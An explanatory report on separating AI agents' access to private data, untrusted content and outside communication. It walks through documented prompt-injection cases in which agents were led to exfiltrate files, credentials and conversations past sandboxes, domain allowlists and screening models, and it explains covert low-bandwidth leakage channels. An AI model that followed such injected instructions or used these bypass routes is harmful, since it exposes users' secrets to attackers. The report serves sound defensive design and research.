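The cloud version of GitHub Copilot has a firewall, which GitHub turns on by default along with a recommended list of allowed package sites. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to its proposed code change, showing the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. The administrators of each code repository can turn the firewall off or allow more domains. Since April 2026, an organisation's owners have been able to make these decisions instead, but repository administrators still make them by default, according to GitHub's *Organization firewall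 settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026). GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may get past the firewall.

GitHub's *About cloud and local sandboxes* describes an optional Copilot sandbox on the user's own computer, which the user turns on with a typed command. When GitHub (2026) released this sandbox as a public preview in June, it isolated only shell commands, and companies could require their staff to use it.

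Network restrictions often do not cover connectors. Copilot's firewall and Claude Code's sandbox both exclude them. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, connector traffic goes through Anthropic's servers and bypasses the list of approved domains. Codex asks for approval when a connector labels an action as destructive, but this works only if the label is accurate. A developer can therefore block network access for every command and still have an agent that reads and posts to a public bug tracker.

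### Partitions and partial restrictions

Atlas's logged-out mode came closest to internet mode, and Brave's AI profile comes close as long as the user doesn't sign in to anything there. Codex comes closest to private-data mode if the user keeps the network off, disables web search and adds no connectors. Even then, the project may include packages that contain text written by strangers.

Lockdown Mode on a personal account removes external communication but leaves private data and untrusted content together. The other modes limit capabilities but don't remove any. For example, a list of approved domains blocks an attacker's own server, but it usually includes sites where anyone can publish, such as GitHub. A careful user could approximate a strict partition by using Brave for the web and an offline Codex for private code. The user would have to maintain the separation, since neither program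 can detect what the user does in the other.

In the table, "narrows" means a mode restricts a capability without removing it. The entries describe each mode before the user adds connectors or logins.

| Mode | Private data | Untrusted content | External communication | On by default? | How a user leaves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockdown Mode, personal account | Keeps | Narrows | Removes | No | Turns it off for one chat or in the settings |
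| Lockdown Mode, managed workspace | Keeps | Narrows | Narrows, depending on the apps allowed | No | A workspace owner changes the user's role |
| Atlas, logged-out mode (until August 2026) | Removes | Keeps | Keeps | The user chose | Approved a login or chose logged-in mode |
| Brave's AI profile | Removes | Keeps | Keeps | Yes, for all AI browsing | Signs in to accounts inside the profile |
| Codex on the user's computer | Keeps | Narrows | Removes | Yes | Approves a command or changes a setting |
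| Codex in the cloud | Narrows to the project | Narrows | Removes | Yes | Turns on internet access for the environment |
| Claude Code's sandbox on the user's computer | Keeps | Keeps | Narrows | No | Approves a domain or a retry outside the sandbox |
| Claude Code in the cloud | Narrows to the project | Narrows | Narrows | Yes | Chooses a wider access level |
| Copilot's sandbox on the user's computer | Keeps | Keeps | Narrows | No | Turns the sandbox off |
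| Copilot in the cloud | Narrows to the project | Narrows | Narrows | Yes | A repository administrator turns off the firewall |

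## How data and instructions cross a partition

Someone who uses Brave for the web and an offline Codex for private code still uses one computer, one download folder and probably one mailbox for both. Anything that both sides of a partition can reach may let private data out, which breaks the partition's secrecy, or let an attacker's instructions in, which breaks its integrity. In 2026 researchers documented such crossings in several widely used products, often through a component that nobody had thought of as a connection.

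### Caches and shared storage

The maintainers of Cline, an AI coding tool with about five million installs, had something close to a partition in their development process. In December 2025 they set up an agent to sort bug reports on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, so the agent regularly read untrusted content. It could run commands, but the maintainers gave it few permissions. A separate automated job held the publishing credentials and published a test version of Cline every night. This job did not need to read bug reports.

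Both jobs used the same cache, which stored downloaded packages so that each run didn't have to fetch them again. The security researcher Adnan Khan explained in *Clinejection* (2026) that an attacker could hijack the sorting agent with a hostile bug report and use it to put altered packages in the cache. The nightly job would then load them and run the attacker's code with access to the credentials. The attacker could use those credentials to publish the ordinary version of Cline too, because the extension marketplaces tie a credential to a publisher and Cline used one publisher for both versions.

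Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, sent several more messages without getting a useful reply, and disclosed it publicly on 9 February. Cline removed the sorting agent the same day, stopped its release jobs from using the cache and replaced its credentials. But it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line program. On 17 February someone used the token that still worked to publish a version that also installed OpenClaw. That version stayed up for about eight hours, and the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Cline then revoked the right token and changed how it publishes to npm. Khan had found signs of tampering in the nightly job's records from around the start of February, but could not establish that the intruder had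 got in through the bug reports.

In the attack Khan described, instructions that enter through the cache lead to the theft of credentials. The Biba conditions forbid the first step, because a job that needs high integrity was reading files that a low-integrity job could write. Khan recommends that jobs with publishing credentials never use a cache, even if releases take a few minutes longer, and that test versions have their own publisher identity.

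In Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for office work, data and instructions could cross by a less obvious route, a service that copied files between the sandbox and external storage. The sandbox was supposed to have no access to outside servers, but this service did, and code inside the sandbox could direct it. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* reports that a malicious add-on could use the service to receive commands and send out mail and files, even after the user pressed the stop button. PromptArmor, a security company, told Microsoft on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had dealt with the problem. A service that works on both sides of a boundary has to enforce the boundary itself, so this one should have connected only to the storage it copied files to and from.

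### Long-term memory

An agent's memory can carry an injection from one session into the next. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) counts everything that survives a session as memory, including notes about the user, instruction files, working folders and the saved state of scheduled jobs. An injection that reaches any of these returns each time the agent starts. Microsoft (2026) calls this memory poisoning and warns that an attacker can do it with hidden text in a document, email or web page, or with a link that opens an assistant with a prompt already filled in. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, points out that an injection could also create a scheduled task that runs every night until somebody notices.

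If both modes share a memory, a web page the agent reads in internet mode on Monday can affect what it does with private files on Thursday. Each mode therefore needs its own memory, and neither should be able to write to the other's.

Shared memory can also leak private data. *The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) describes how Claude's chat assistant adds a summary of the user's recent conversations to every new one and can search older ones. Because of the summary, a new chat with internet access also has private data from the start, though a user who attaches nothing and asks about a coffee shop might reasonably assume it doesn't.

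Anthropic had anticipated part of this danger and restricted which addresses Claude's web-fetch tool could open. The tool could open addresses that the user had typed or that a web search had returned, so an injection could not make it open an invented address containing private data. Willison explains the gap that Paul found in July 2026, which was that the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a website that led Claude through a series of links. Although the tool only read pages, the choice of links revealed the user's name, employer and home town to the server.

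Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally. It stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages, which blocks one route by which data can leave. A strict partition would also keep the memory summary and the search of older conversations out of web sessions, so Paul's website could have stolen only the current conversation.

### Documents

En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), a post by the data scientist Håkon Måløy, describes how instructions can spread from one Word document to another. Suppose an employee drafts a report with Microsoft's Copilot and gives it a supplier's document that contains instructions a human reader cannot see. Copilot may mistake them for part of the employee's request, alter the draft, and copy the instructions into it. If a colleague later uses the finished report as a source, the same thing can happen again without the supplier's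 document.

In a financial report, for example, the altered draft might halve the correct figures, according to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*. Word removes colour and font size before it passes text to the model, so the model receives words that are invisible on the page as ordinary text.

This attack brings instructions in without having to send any secret out. Gridinsoft's *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* (2026) notes that there is no public evidence of attacks on real organisations, and that nobody has shown the instructions taking effect when a person merely opens or shares the file. Microsoft has nevertheless struggled to fix the flaw. Måløy gave the company 144 days before publishing. It made two changes, including a switch to a newer model, but he could still reproduce the attack, according to TechRadar's *Expert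 warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*.

A partition based on where a file comes from could keep the supplier's document away from the private side, but it would let in the finished report, because an employee wrote that on a company computer. Biba's low-water mark, if applied to outputs as well, would label the report untrusted, because an agent that has read an untrusted document could produce only untrusted documents. The label would have to stay with the report through every email, edit and shared folder. In an office where most reports draw on something from outside, most reports would soon be labeled untrusted.

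Gridinsoft suggests that people check AI-written documents before they become sources for the next task. Anthropic warns that content can also gain undeserved trust as it passes between agents. If a main agent trusts its helper's summary more than the web page it came from, it will also give more trust to any injected instructions that survive in the summary.

### Permitted destinations

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can reach only approved internet addresses. One of them is Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to function. Two days after Cowork's release in January 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated a leak through that service. Hidden instructions in an uploaded document caused the agent to send a confidential loan estimate to the attacker's account in Anthropic's file storage. The software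 guarding the boundary let the file through because its destination was on the approved list.

The researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported this weakness in an earlier Claude product. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) dates the discovery to October 2025. Anthropic had acknowledged the report but had not fixed the flaw.

In its later account, Anthropic concludes that an approved address is better understood as a "capability grant", because a hijacked agent can use every function available there. The company added a proxy that passes requests to its service only if they carry the session's own token, so it rejects an attacker's key.

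Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, had a similar leak that same month. Willison traces it to a rule that let the program load images from a Google domain. The domain also hosts Google Forms, which can store data included in a request. An injection in one email caused the assistant to submit the contents of dozens of other emails to an attacker's form. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the flaw.

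A list of allowed domains did not stop secrets from leaving either product, but a rule that named the permitted operations and accounts would have. Such rules take more work to write because someone has to find out what each approved service can do. Pluto Security lists package registries and GitHub among the destinations that Cowork permits for business customers, and each would need to be checked in this way.

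The riskiest permitted destination may be inside the organisation. Copilot Cowork asks for approval before it sends an email or a message in Teams, Microsoft's chat program, unless the recipient is the user. Messages to the user can still leak data, even though the user can already read everything the agent can. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* found that these messages could contain images from outside servers, so opening one sent a request to the internet. A hijacked agent could include download links to the user's files in that request, and the links worked for anyone who had them. The attack succeeded in all five trials.

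PromptArmor describes this as a risk in the product's design. It proposes that administrators block downloads of sensitive files, but staff could then view those files only in a browser and couldn't print them or open them in Word or Excel. A narrower rule would stop outside images from loading in anything the agent sends. In a partition, this rule has to apply to every program that displays the private agent's output, because a mail program with internet access can leak data by loading an image even if the agent itself has no internet access.

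### The user as a carrier

In February 2026 an Anthropic security researcher tricked a colleague with an email that looked like an ordinary request for help and included a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with instructions to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic explains that its model-based defences compare the agent's actions with the user's wishes, and the user had apparently asked for this. It adds that a human contractor would have done the same. Only restrictions outside the model would have helped, such as blocking the outgoing request and keeping the credentials where the agent could not read them.

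The investigation nearly created another crossing when employees discussed the working prompt in Slack, the company's chat system. Someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, and the team added a marker to the thread so it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

A user can carry instructions across a partition by clicking a link. Oasis Security's *Claude.ai Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration* describes a search result that looked like a normal link to Claude but opened it with a hidden prompt already in place. The prompt made Claude send the user's conversations out through the same Anthropic file service as in the Cowork leak.

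Under a strict partition, only the user has legitimate access to both modes, much as employees with removable drives have access to both sides of an air gap. A malicious prompt that a user pastes into private-data mode can still do damage there, but it cannot send stolen credentials out. Copying in the other direction is harder to control. Someone who pastes an error log into internet mode to ask what it means may not notice a customer's name on line 40, and software on the internet side cannot reliably detect that the name is private.

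Using separate machines without a shared clipboard makes copying text across the partition slower and more deliberate. An organisation can also send all transfers through one gate that accepts only messages with predefined data types or a limited length. Neither measure stops a user who retypes the text or photographs the screen.

### Trust zones in the browser

A browser with a built-in agent contains most of these crossings at once. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* divides such a browser and its surroundings into four trust zones:

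- the chat context, which includes the conversation and the agent's working state
- third-party servers, where the model usually runs
- browsing origins, meaning the separate websites that hold the user's data
- the external network, which includes attackers' sites and files

Every tool the agent has moves data between these zones, and Trail of Bits names four kinds of movement that can cause harm.

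| Movement | From | To | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | External network | Chat context | The agent summarises a hostile page |
| Context in | Browsing origins | Chat context, then often the model's supplier | The agent reads the user's mail |
| Reverse context in | Chat context | Browsing origins | The agent logs the user in to a site |
| Context out | Chat context | External network | The agent requests a web page |

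Injection alone can make an agent give a false answer. In one test, the auditors got an agent to say that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. Injection with context out leaks the conversation, and adding context in also leaks data from the user's accounts. The auditors combined injection with reverse context in to silently log a user in to an account that the attacker controlled. The user might then disclose private information by typing it into that account.

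Trail of Bits compares these attacks to two older ones. In cross-site scripting, text from an attacker runs as part of a trusted page. In cross-site request forgery, a hostile page makes the browser send another site a request that includes the user's login. Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy, which already keeps websites apart, to agents. The browser would keep a set *O* of the origins whose content has entered the chat, counting each attached file as a separate origin. The agent could then send a request to site *x* only if *O* ⊆ {*x*}. It could contact any site from an empty chat, only the same site if the chat held content from one site, and no site if the chat held content from two or more.

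In effect, the browser creates a new partition for each conversation. This would have stopped Brave's attack on Comet, in which the agent moved from a Reddit page to the user's accounts on other sites. It is also very restrictive. Trail of Bits treats a web search as content from several origins, so the rule, read literally, would prevent an agent that has searched the web from opening any of the results.

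The rule would probably not have stopped Paul's attack on Claude, because the links led back to the site that Claude was already reading, and a memory summary is neither a page nor an attachment. If the browser counted memory as an origin, it would block the attack, but it would also stop any chat with memory from opening a web page. The rule also cannot separate different people's content within one site or mailbox. Trail of Bits stole contact names and message snippets from an Instagram account by sending the account a direct message, and noted that the data could leave through Instagram's own chat.

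For the short term, Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser with none of the user's logins, which is close to what Brave does.

### Incomplete partitions and unavoidable crossings

Most of these leaks are weak evidence against a strict partition, because the products did not have one. Claude Cowork, Copilot Cowork and Claude's chat assistant each let one agent handle both private data and untrusted content, and relied on controlling what data could leave. Cline's release process came closer to a partition, but it failed because the bug-sorting job and the nightly release job shared a cache. The damage could spread further because the test and ordinary versions of Cline had the same publisher identity. Ordinary software could have blocked each of these routes.

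A sceptic could object that designers will always overlook some component. Anthropic found that the standard isolation software in its products worked, but the proxy its own engineers had written failed. That is a reason to give the two sides separate machines, accounts and storage, and to build as few custom gateways between them as possible.

Documents and users are a more serious problem for partitioning itself, because people need both to cross. No rule can admit a client's contract and keep out every sentence that an attacker might have put in it. Once private-data mode accepts outside documents, its integrity is no longer guaranteed. Microsoft's two unsuccessful repairs to Copilot in Word suggest that better models will not soon restore that guarantee. A hostile document does not break the guarantee of secrecy as long as the agent has no way to send anything out, but a user can break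 it by copying the agent's output to the internet without reading it closely.

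## Two agents joined by a restricted channel

An agent in private-data mode need not read a client's contract if another agent reads it and passes on only the end date and the price. Several research groups have built such pairs, in which only one agent reads untrusted content and only the other has dangerous tools. Ordinary software controls what passes between them, as it does between the two halves of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. The designs differ mainly in how much they let through.

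### The dual-LLM pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed one of the earliest designs. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, such as sending email. A quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools, and Willison expects it to go rogue at any moment. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and carries values between the two models. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the work goes like this:

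1. The privileged model requests the latest email under the name $VAR1.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it, but the privileged model sees only the name.
3. The privileged model requests a summary of $VAR1 from the quarantined model.
4. The controller inserts the email's text into that request, runs the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2.
5. The privileged model tells the controller to display $VAR2, and the user reads the summary.

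Programmers call this passing a value by reference. If the email contains an instruction to delete the whole mailbox, the instruction reaches only a model that cannot delete anything.

The privileged model can also use a name in a tool call. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a quarantined model finds an email address in a document, and the privileged model sends a message to that address without seeing it. An injection in the document could substitute the attacker's address. Willison later explained that Google DeepMind's CaMeL addresses this kind of flaw by checking where each value may go.

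The answer can also leak whatever the query contained. Dongol assumes that a hijacked quarantined model's answer can depend on everything the model receives, including secrets. If the query combines a stranger's email with the user's calendar, the drafted reply may contain the calendar.

The pattern works for tasks whose steps do not depend on what the text says, such as summarising an email. It fails when the privileged model needs the content to choose its next action. For example, an agent cannot fix a bug without reading the bug report, or agree on a meeting time without seeing which times the other person offered. Willison called his solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake could let untrusted text through. A hostile summary could also persuade the user to paste private data into an attacker's website.

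Willison allowed one exception. The controller may show the privileged model an answer from a fixed set of categories, because software can check that the answer is one of them.

### Numbers and fixed choices

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) turned this exception into a general method. The quarantined agent may send the privileged agent whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values, and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. It may not send free text, because a field long enough to describe a bug could also hold a command. Microsoft's FIDES included a similar suggestion at about the same time.

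This rules out summaries too, since a hijacked agent can copy an injection into its summary. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested this by splitting a mail assistant into a reader, which could only store summaries, and an actor, which could send email. Of 649 injections that had worked on the undivided assistant, two still worked after the split. None worked when the reader also had to arrange its summary in set fields, such as subject and action items. But some of those fields held free text, and injected content still got into 63.7 percent of the summaries. The attacks were aimed at a single agent, and an attacker who designed them to survive the handover, which Cheng and Tsao did not test, would probably do better.

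Jacob and colleagues tried their method on three tasks. In one, a shopping agent chose products using customer reviews, one of which contained an injection. The quarantined agent gave each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supported the product and one for its relevance. The privileged agent saw only the median scores and the number of reviews. In another task, an agent arranged meetings by email, and its quarantined half reduced each email thread to a list of one-hour slots.

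The third agent fixed bugs in real software. Its quarantined half read the bug report and returned a bug type from a list of about 50, along with file and line numbers. A planning agent used this information to write three possible repairs. A judge that could read the bug report picked one, but could return only its number.

| Task | Completed by one agent | Completed by split agents | Attacks that worked on one agent | Attacks that worked on split agents |
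|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Arranging meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The split did not reduce performance in the first two tasks, where the privileged agent needed only scores or times. In the third, converting bug reports to the restricted format lost too much information. Jacob and colleagues also had to test that format extensively on a separate set of practice bugs, and a developer would have to do similar work for each new kind of task.

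The meeting agent can expose other agents to untrusted text, a weakness that its attack figure doesn't measure. The other person's description of the meeting crosses the channel by reference, so the privileged agent never reads it. But the software writes the description into the user's calendar, and any agent that later opens the calendar will read it. In a partition, that calendar entry would have to keep a label marking it as untrusted.

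### False values

A value can have the right type and still be false. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate quarantined model reads each file and reports only whether it is an invoice. An injection in a file can make the model label that file an invoice, so that the agent sends it to accounts, but it cannot cause any other file to be sent. An injection in a CV can make a quarantined model report twenty years of experience for a beginner.

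In both cases, the attacker could have achieved as much with a fake invoice or a lie in the CV, so the injection adds little. This is reassuring only when a lie would do limited damage. If a "true" from the quarantined agent releases a payment, one bit is enough to steal the money. A developer therefore has to check whether the worst action that any permitted value can trigger is acceptable.

Some false values are easy to catch or have little effect. The private side can reject a flight price above the user's limit, and one hostile review hardly changes the median rating across twenty reviews. These defenses fail if the attacker quotes a plausible price or writes most of the reviews.

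### How much a channel can carry

A message that can take *n* different values carries at most log₂ *n* bits. A choice among 8 values carries up to 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of them. ASCII has 95 printable characters, so each carries up to log₂ 95 ≈ 6.57 bits, and 100 of them carry up to about 657. Readable English uses only a fraction of that capacity, but 100 characters are still enough for a sentence or two.

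A low-capacity channel protects against injected instructions mainly because the developer can read every possible message in advance and confirm that none is an instruction. The developer can do this when the channel allows 8 values, but nobody can do it for 2⁶⁵⁷ possible messages.

The type of a value does not limit capacity by itself. An integer of unlimited size could encode an entire book, and a 64-bit number can hold nine printable characters. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists because a long list of numbers could encode text. Each number also needs a permitted range. A string limited to 100 characters needs a permitted alphabet, since Unicode has more than 100,000 characters and could raise the string's capacity above 1,600 bits.

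Timing can also carry information. In one of Dongol's examples, the user approves the exact wording of a reply, and the monitor blocks any other message. An injection makes the agent try to send a private value first. If that value matches the approved reply, the message leaves one step early. Otherwise the monitor blocks it, and the reply leaves at the usual time. An attacker who can time the message learns whether the private value matches the reply.

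### Twin Agent's short hints

Free text is more useful than numbers when nobody can predict which facts a task will need. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) uses free text between two agents. The Explore Agent reads untrusted content and cannot take privileged actions. The Safe Agent takes those actions and never reads the untrusted content directly. At each step, the Explore Agent may send the Safe Agent a free-text hint of limited length.

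In their notation, *T* is the trusted content, *U* the untrusted content, and *Iₜ* the history of the work up to step *t*. An ordinary agent chooses its action *Aₜ* from all three:

*Aₜ* = π(*T*, *U*, *Iₜ*)

Twin Agent replaces this with two steps, in which *Hₜ* is the hint:

*Hₜ* = πₑ(*T*, *U*, *Iₜ*), with a length of at most *b*

*Aₜ* = πₛ(*T*, *Hₜ*, *Iₜ*)

The aim is for the Safe Agent to act as the ordinary agent would have. The Explore Agent sees the Safe Agent's history, so it can send only the information the Safe Agent lacks. For example, if the Safe Agent has already found the faulty file, it may need only the error message from the bug report. Hu and colleagues took this idea from video compression, where a file can store the difference between a predicted frame and the real one.

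They set *b* at 100 characters for SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bugs in open-source software, and for 60 customer-management and finance tasks from DecodingTrust-Agent. They allowed 200 characters for AgentDojo, which simulates office, travel, banking and chat tools. A second model screened the hints for injections, at least in the bug-fixing tests.

| Benchmark | Model | Completed by one agent | Completed by Twin Agent | Attacks that worked on one agent | Attacks that worked on Twin Agent |
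|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, 232 bugs | GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 62.5% | 97.0% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | 62.9% | 41.5% | 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent | GPT-5.2 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.7% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 3.3% |

A pair of agents that could not communicate fixed none of the 232 bugs, so the fixes depended on the hints. Hints also worked much better than the numbers and fixed choices used by Jacob and colleagues, whose split agents lost about a third of their successes on a similar set of bugs with the same model. However, completion fell from 90.5 to 66.7 percent in the part of AgentDojo that simulates the chat program Slack, a large loss that is not apparent from the AgentDojo average. Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run as a single agent on the bug-fixing tasks.

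### Whether short injections work

Twin Agent's security depends on Hu and colleagues' assumption that it is hard to write an injection that fits into a hint, gets past the screening model and still persuades a strong Safe Agent. The attacks in the table did not test this properly, because they were fixed texts that were not tailored to Twin Agent's design.

The researchers therefore built an attack for the bug-fixing version. An attacking model that had the screening model's instructions wrote hints of up to 100 characters and revised them over as many as 100 rounds, which produced 20 polished hints. The researchers put one of these hints into each bug report, with an order to the Explore Agent to copy it word for word. In separate tests, the Explore Agent always obeyed, and the Safe Agent never carried out the attack in its next action. But when the researchers ran 232 whole tasks, malicious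 hints got past the screening model in 57, and the Safe Agent eventually carried out the attack in 11 (4.7 percent of the total).

Hu and colleagues reran the 11 tasks five times each without another successful attack, and attributed the earlier successes to chance. The risk is still substantial if the attacker can file many reports. If each attempt has a 4.7 percent chance of success, 15 independent attempts would give roughly even odds of at least one success.

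One of the successful hints contained no command, only a false report that a file failed to load because a certain code was missing from its end. The Safe Agent investigated and eventually added the code, as the attacker wanted. Screening for instructions is a poor defence against such hints, because a false bug report looks much like a real one.

The assumption also depends on which model the Safe Agent runs. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) had an attacking model write injections using 132 different techniques and revise the ones that failed, with up to 529 attempts per scenario. The attacks succeeded in 42.9 percent of the AgentDojo scenarios against the open model Qwen3.6-35B, but in only 6 of 97 against Claude Haiku 5.5. This difference is a good reason to choose a robust model, but it is not evidence that short injections succeed less often than long ones.

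For strong models, the assumption therefore usually holds but is not guaranteed. Hu and colleagues offer no formal proof. When they tested limits from 50 to 200 characters, longer hints helped the Safe Agent finish more tasks but also helped more attacks succeed.

A short message can also direct an agent to a longer one. *OTora* (2026), a study of attacks that make agents do needless reasoning, uses short triggers to lead an agent to a page where the attacker has placed the full text. A private-data agent with no internet access could not open that page, so the partition makes the length limit more effective against this attack. The attacker could still point the agent to a file already on the private side, such as a downloaded code package.

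### Repeated messages

A limit on each message does not limit the total amount of information that reaches the Safe Agent. The agent keeps earlier hints in its history, so 30 hints of 100 characters can bring in 3,000 characters, or up to about 19,700 bits. An attacker could try to split an instruction across several hints that each look harmless.

In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents assemble instructions this way. They split a malicious instruction into two fragments, for example one about a confidential report and one about an outside recipient, and added a cue to combine them. With the fragments in separate tool results and 16,000 tokens of filler text, the attack worked 47.6 percent of the time on average across seven models, ranging from zero for GPT-5.6 Luna to 96.3 percent for Ministral 3 14B.

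These conditions differ from Twin Agent's. Lee and colleagues repeated each fragment three times, and the attack never worked on the four models they tested with the fragments in a single result and no filler. A 100-character hint has no room for filler, though the Safe Agent's long history might have a similar effect. Hu and colleagues did not test attacks spread over several hints because of the cost. Until somebody does, limiting the total length of hints in a task, as well as the length of each one, is sensible.

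Repeated use of the channel is more dangerous when secrets can pass from the agent with private data to the agent with internet access. Jacob and colleagues let the privileged agent send the quarantined agent anything, which is reasonable because their quarantined agent has no tools that could leak it. An agent in internet mode does have such tools, so a partition has to restrict the channel in both directions. Twin Agent in its present form would not meet this requirement, because the Explore Agent reads the Safe Agent's whole history and would become a mixed setup if it had internet access.

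Low capacity also protects secrets less well than it protects against instructions. An attacker who sends in an instruction has to persuade a model to follow it, but a hijacked private-data agent only has to encode a secret in a way the attacker's software can decode. A six-digit login code contains about 20 bits, so seven choices among 8 values can carry it. In the Lisbon trip example, a request that names two of the next 26 weekends has 325 possible versions and so carries about 8 bits. Two such requests could reveal a four-digit PIN to a hostile travel site.

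Capping the number of requests slows this kind of leak but does not stop it. It is safer if the user chooses the weekends, or if the harness finalizes the outgoing request before the private-data agent reads anything a stranger could have written.

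## Fine-grained information-flow control

Information-flow control labels each value inside a single system, so it can make finer distinctions than a partition. A partition treats everything on the private side alike, blocking a harmless line from a diary just as it blocks a password.

### Labels and lattices

The theory goes back to Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). A lattice here is a set of labels ordered by how restrictive they are. Data may move from label *x* to label *y* only if *y* is at least as restrictive as *x*, written *x* ⊑ *y*. Any two labels have a join, written *x* ⊔ *y*, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both.

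*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this theory to agents. In the simplest version, each value is labeled trusted or untrusted, and public or secret. Trusted public data is at the bottom of the lattice and can go anywhere. Untrusted secret data, such as a stranger's email in a private inbox, is at the top. Trusted secret data and untrusted public data are in between, and neither may flow to the other. A strict partition has only these two middle categories, so the inbox does not properly fit either.

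The secrecy label can also be a list of the people who may read the data. When a program combines two values, the result keeps only the readers that both lists share, and it counts as trusted only if both inputs were trusted. With *I* for the integrity label and *R* for the set of readers:

(*I₁*, *R₁*) ⊔ (*I₂*, *R₂*) = (*I₁* ⊔ *I₂*, *R₁* ∩ *R₂*)

A language model's output gets the join of the labels on everything the model read, because the software cannot determine which parts the model used.

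*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) names two checks that the software can apply before a tool call. A call passes the "trusted action" check if the decision to make it, and any arguments that matter for security, came from trusted text. It passes the "permitted flow" check if every recipient is on the data's list of readers.

### A four-step example

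Suppose Ana asks her agent to compare a supplier's new quote with the department's budget and tell her colleague Ben whether they can afford it. The supplier, Carla, has emailed the quote to Ana and Ben and hidden in it an instruction to send her the budget.

| Step | What the agent does | Label of the new item | Label of the context window afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads Ana's request | Trusted; anyone may read it | Trusted; anyone |
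| 2 | Opens the budget | Trusted; Ana and Ben | Trusted; Ana and Ben |
| 3 | Opens Carla's email | Untrusted; Ana, Ben and Carla | Untrusted; Ana and Ben |
| 4 | Requests a message to Carla containing the budget | Untrusted; Ana and Ben | Unchanged; the software blocks the message |

The call at step 4 fails both checks. An untrusted email was in the context window when the model made the decision, and Carla is not among the message's permitted readers.

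A message to Ben at the same point would fail the first check but pass the second. Kolluri and colleagues allow a message to be sent if it passes either check, so Ben would get an answer. A stricter deployment could require both. A payment to Carla must pass the first check, which it would fail.

Under the looser rule, Carla can still influence what Ben reads. Her email could make the agent report that the quote is affordable when it isn't.

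### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which builds on the dual-LLM pattern. The privileged model turns the user's request into a complete program before the quarantined model reads anything, so a prompt injection cannot change the program.

An injection can still change a value that the program uses, such as an email address that the quarantined model looks up in a document. CaMeL therefore tags each value with its origin and permitted recipients, and each tool has a policy about those tags. The policy for sending mail might require the address to come from a trusted source. Girrens and Wang (2026) note in *SPA* that such policies can express rules that a simple comparison of labels cannot, but that the protection depends on someone writing a correct and complete policy for every tool.

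CaMeL's policies prevent it from completing many legitimate tasks. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) tested it on the 21 tasks in AgentDojo's simulated version of Slack. With policies on, CaMeL completed between 4 tasks (with Claude Sonnet 5) and 6 (with Claude Opus 4.8), compared with 13 to 17 with policies off.

The researchers' own system, ELBA, completed 8 to 10 of the tasks with policies enforced. An ELBA agent writes short Haskell programs, and a program can call a new agent to examine what it has fetched and decide what to do next. CaMeL's fixed program does not allow this. ELBA took about three times as long to run. The two systems also enforced different policies, so design alone does not explain the gap between them.

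### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues at Microsoft published in May 2025, hides a tool's output from the planning model only if the output's label is more restrictive than the current context window's. It stores such output in a variable, and the model sees only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool, query a quarantined model about it, or open it. Opening it gives the whole context window the variable's label.

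In Ana's case, FIDES would put Carla's email into a variable, and the context window would stay trusted. The planning model could have the quarantined model check whether the quote is within budget and return true or false. FIDES can record an answer's type in its label, so a policy can let a decision depend on an untrusted true-or-false answer but not on an untrusted paragraph. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their tests because few of the tasks needed it.

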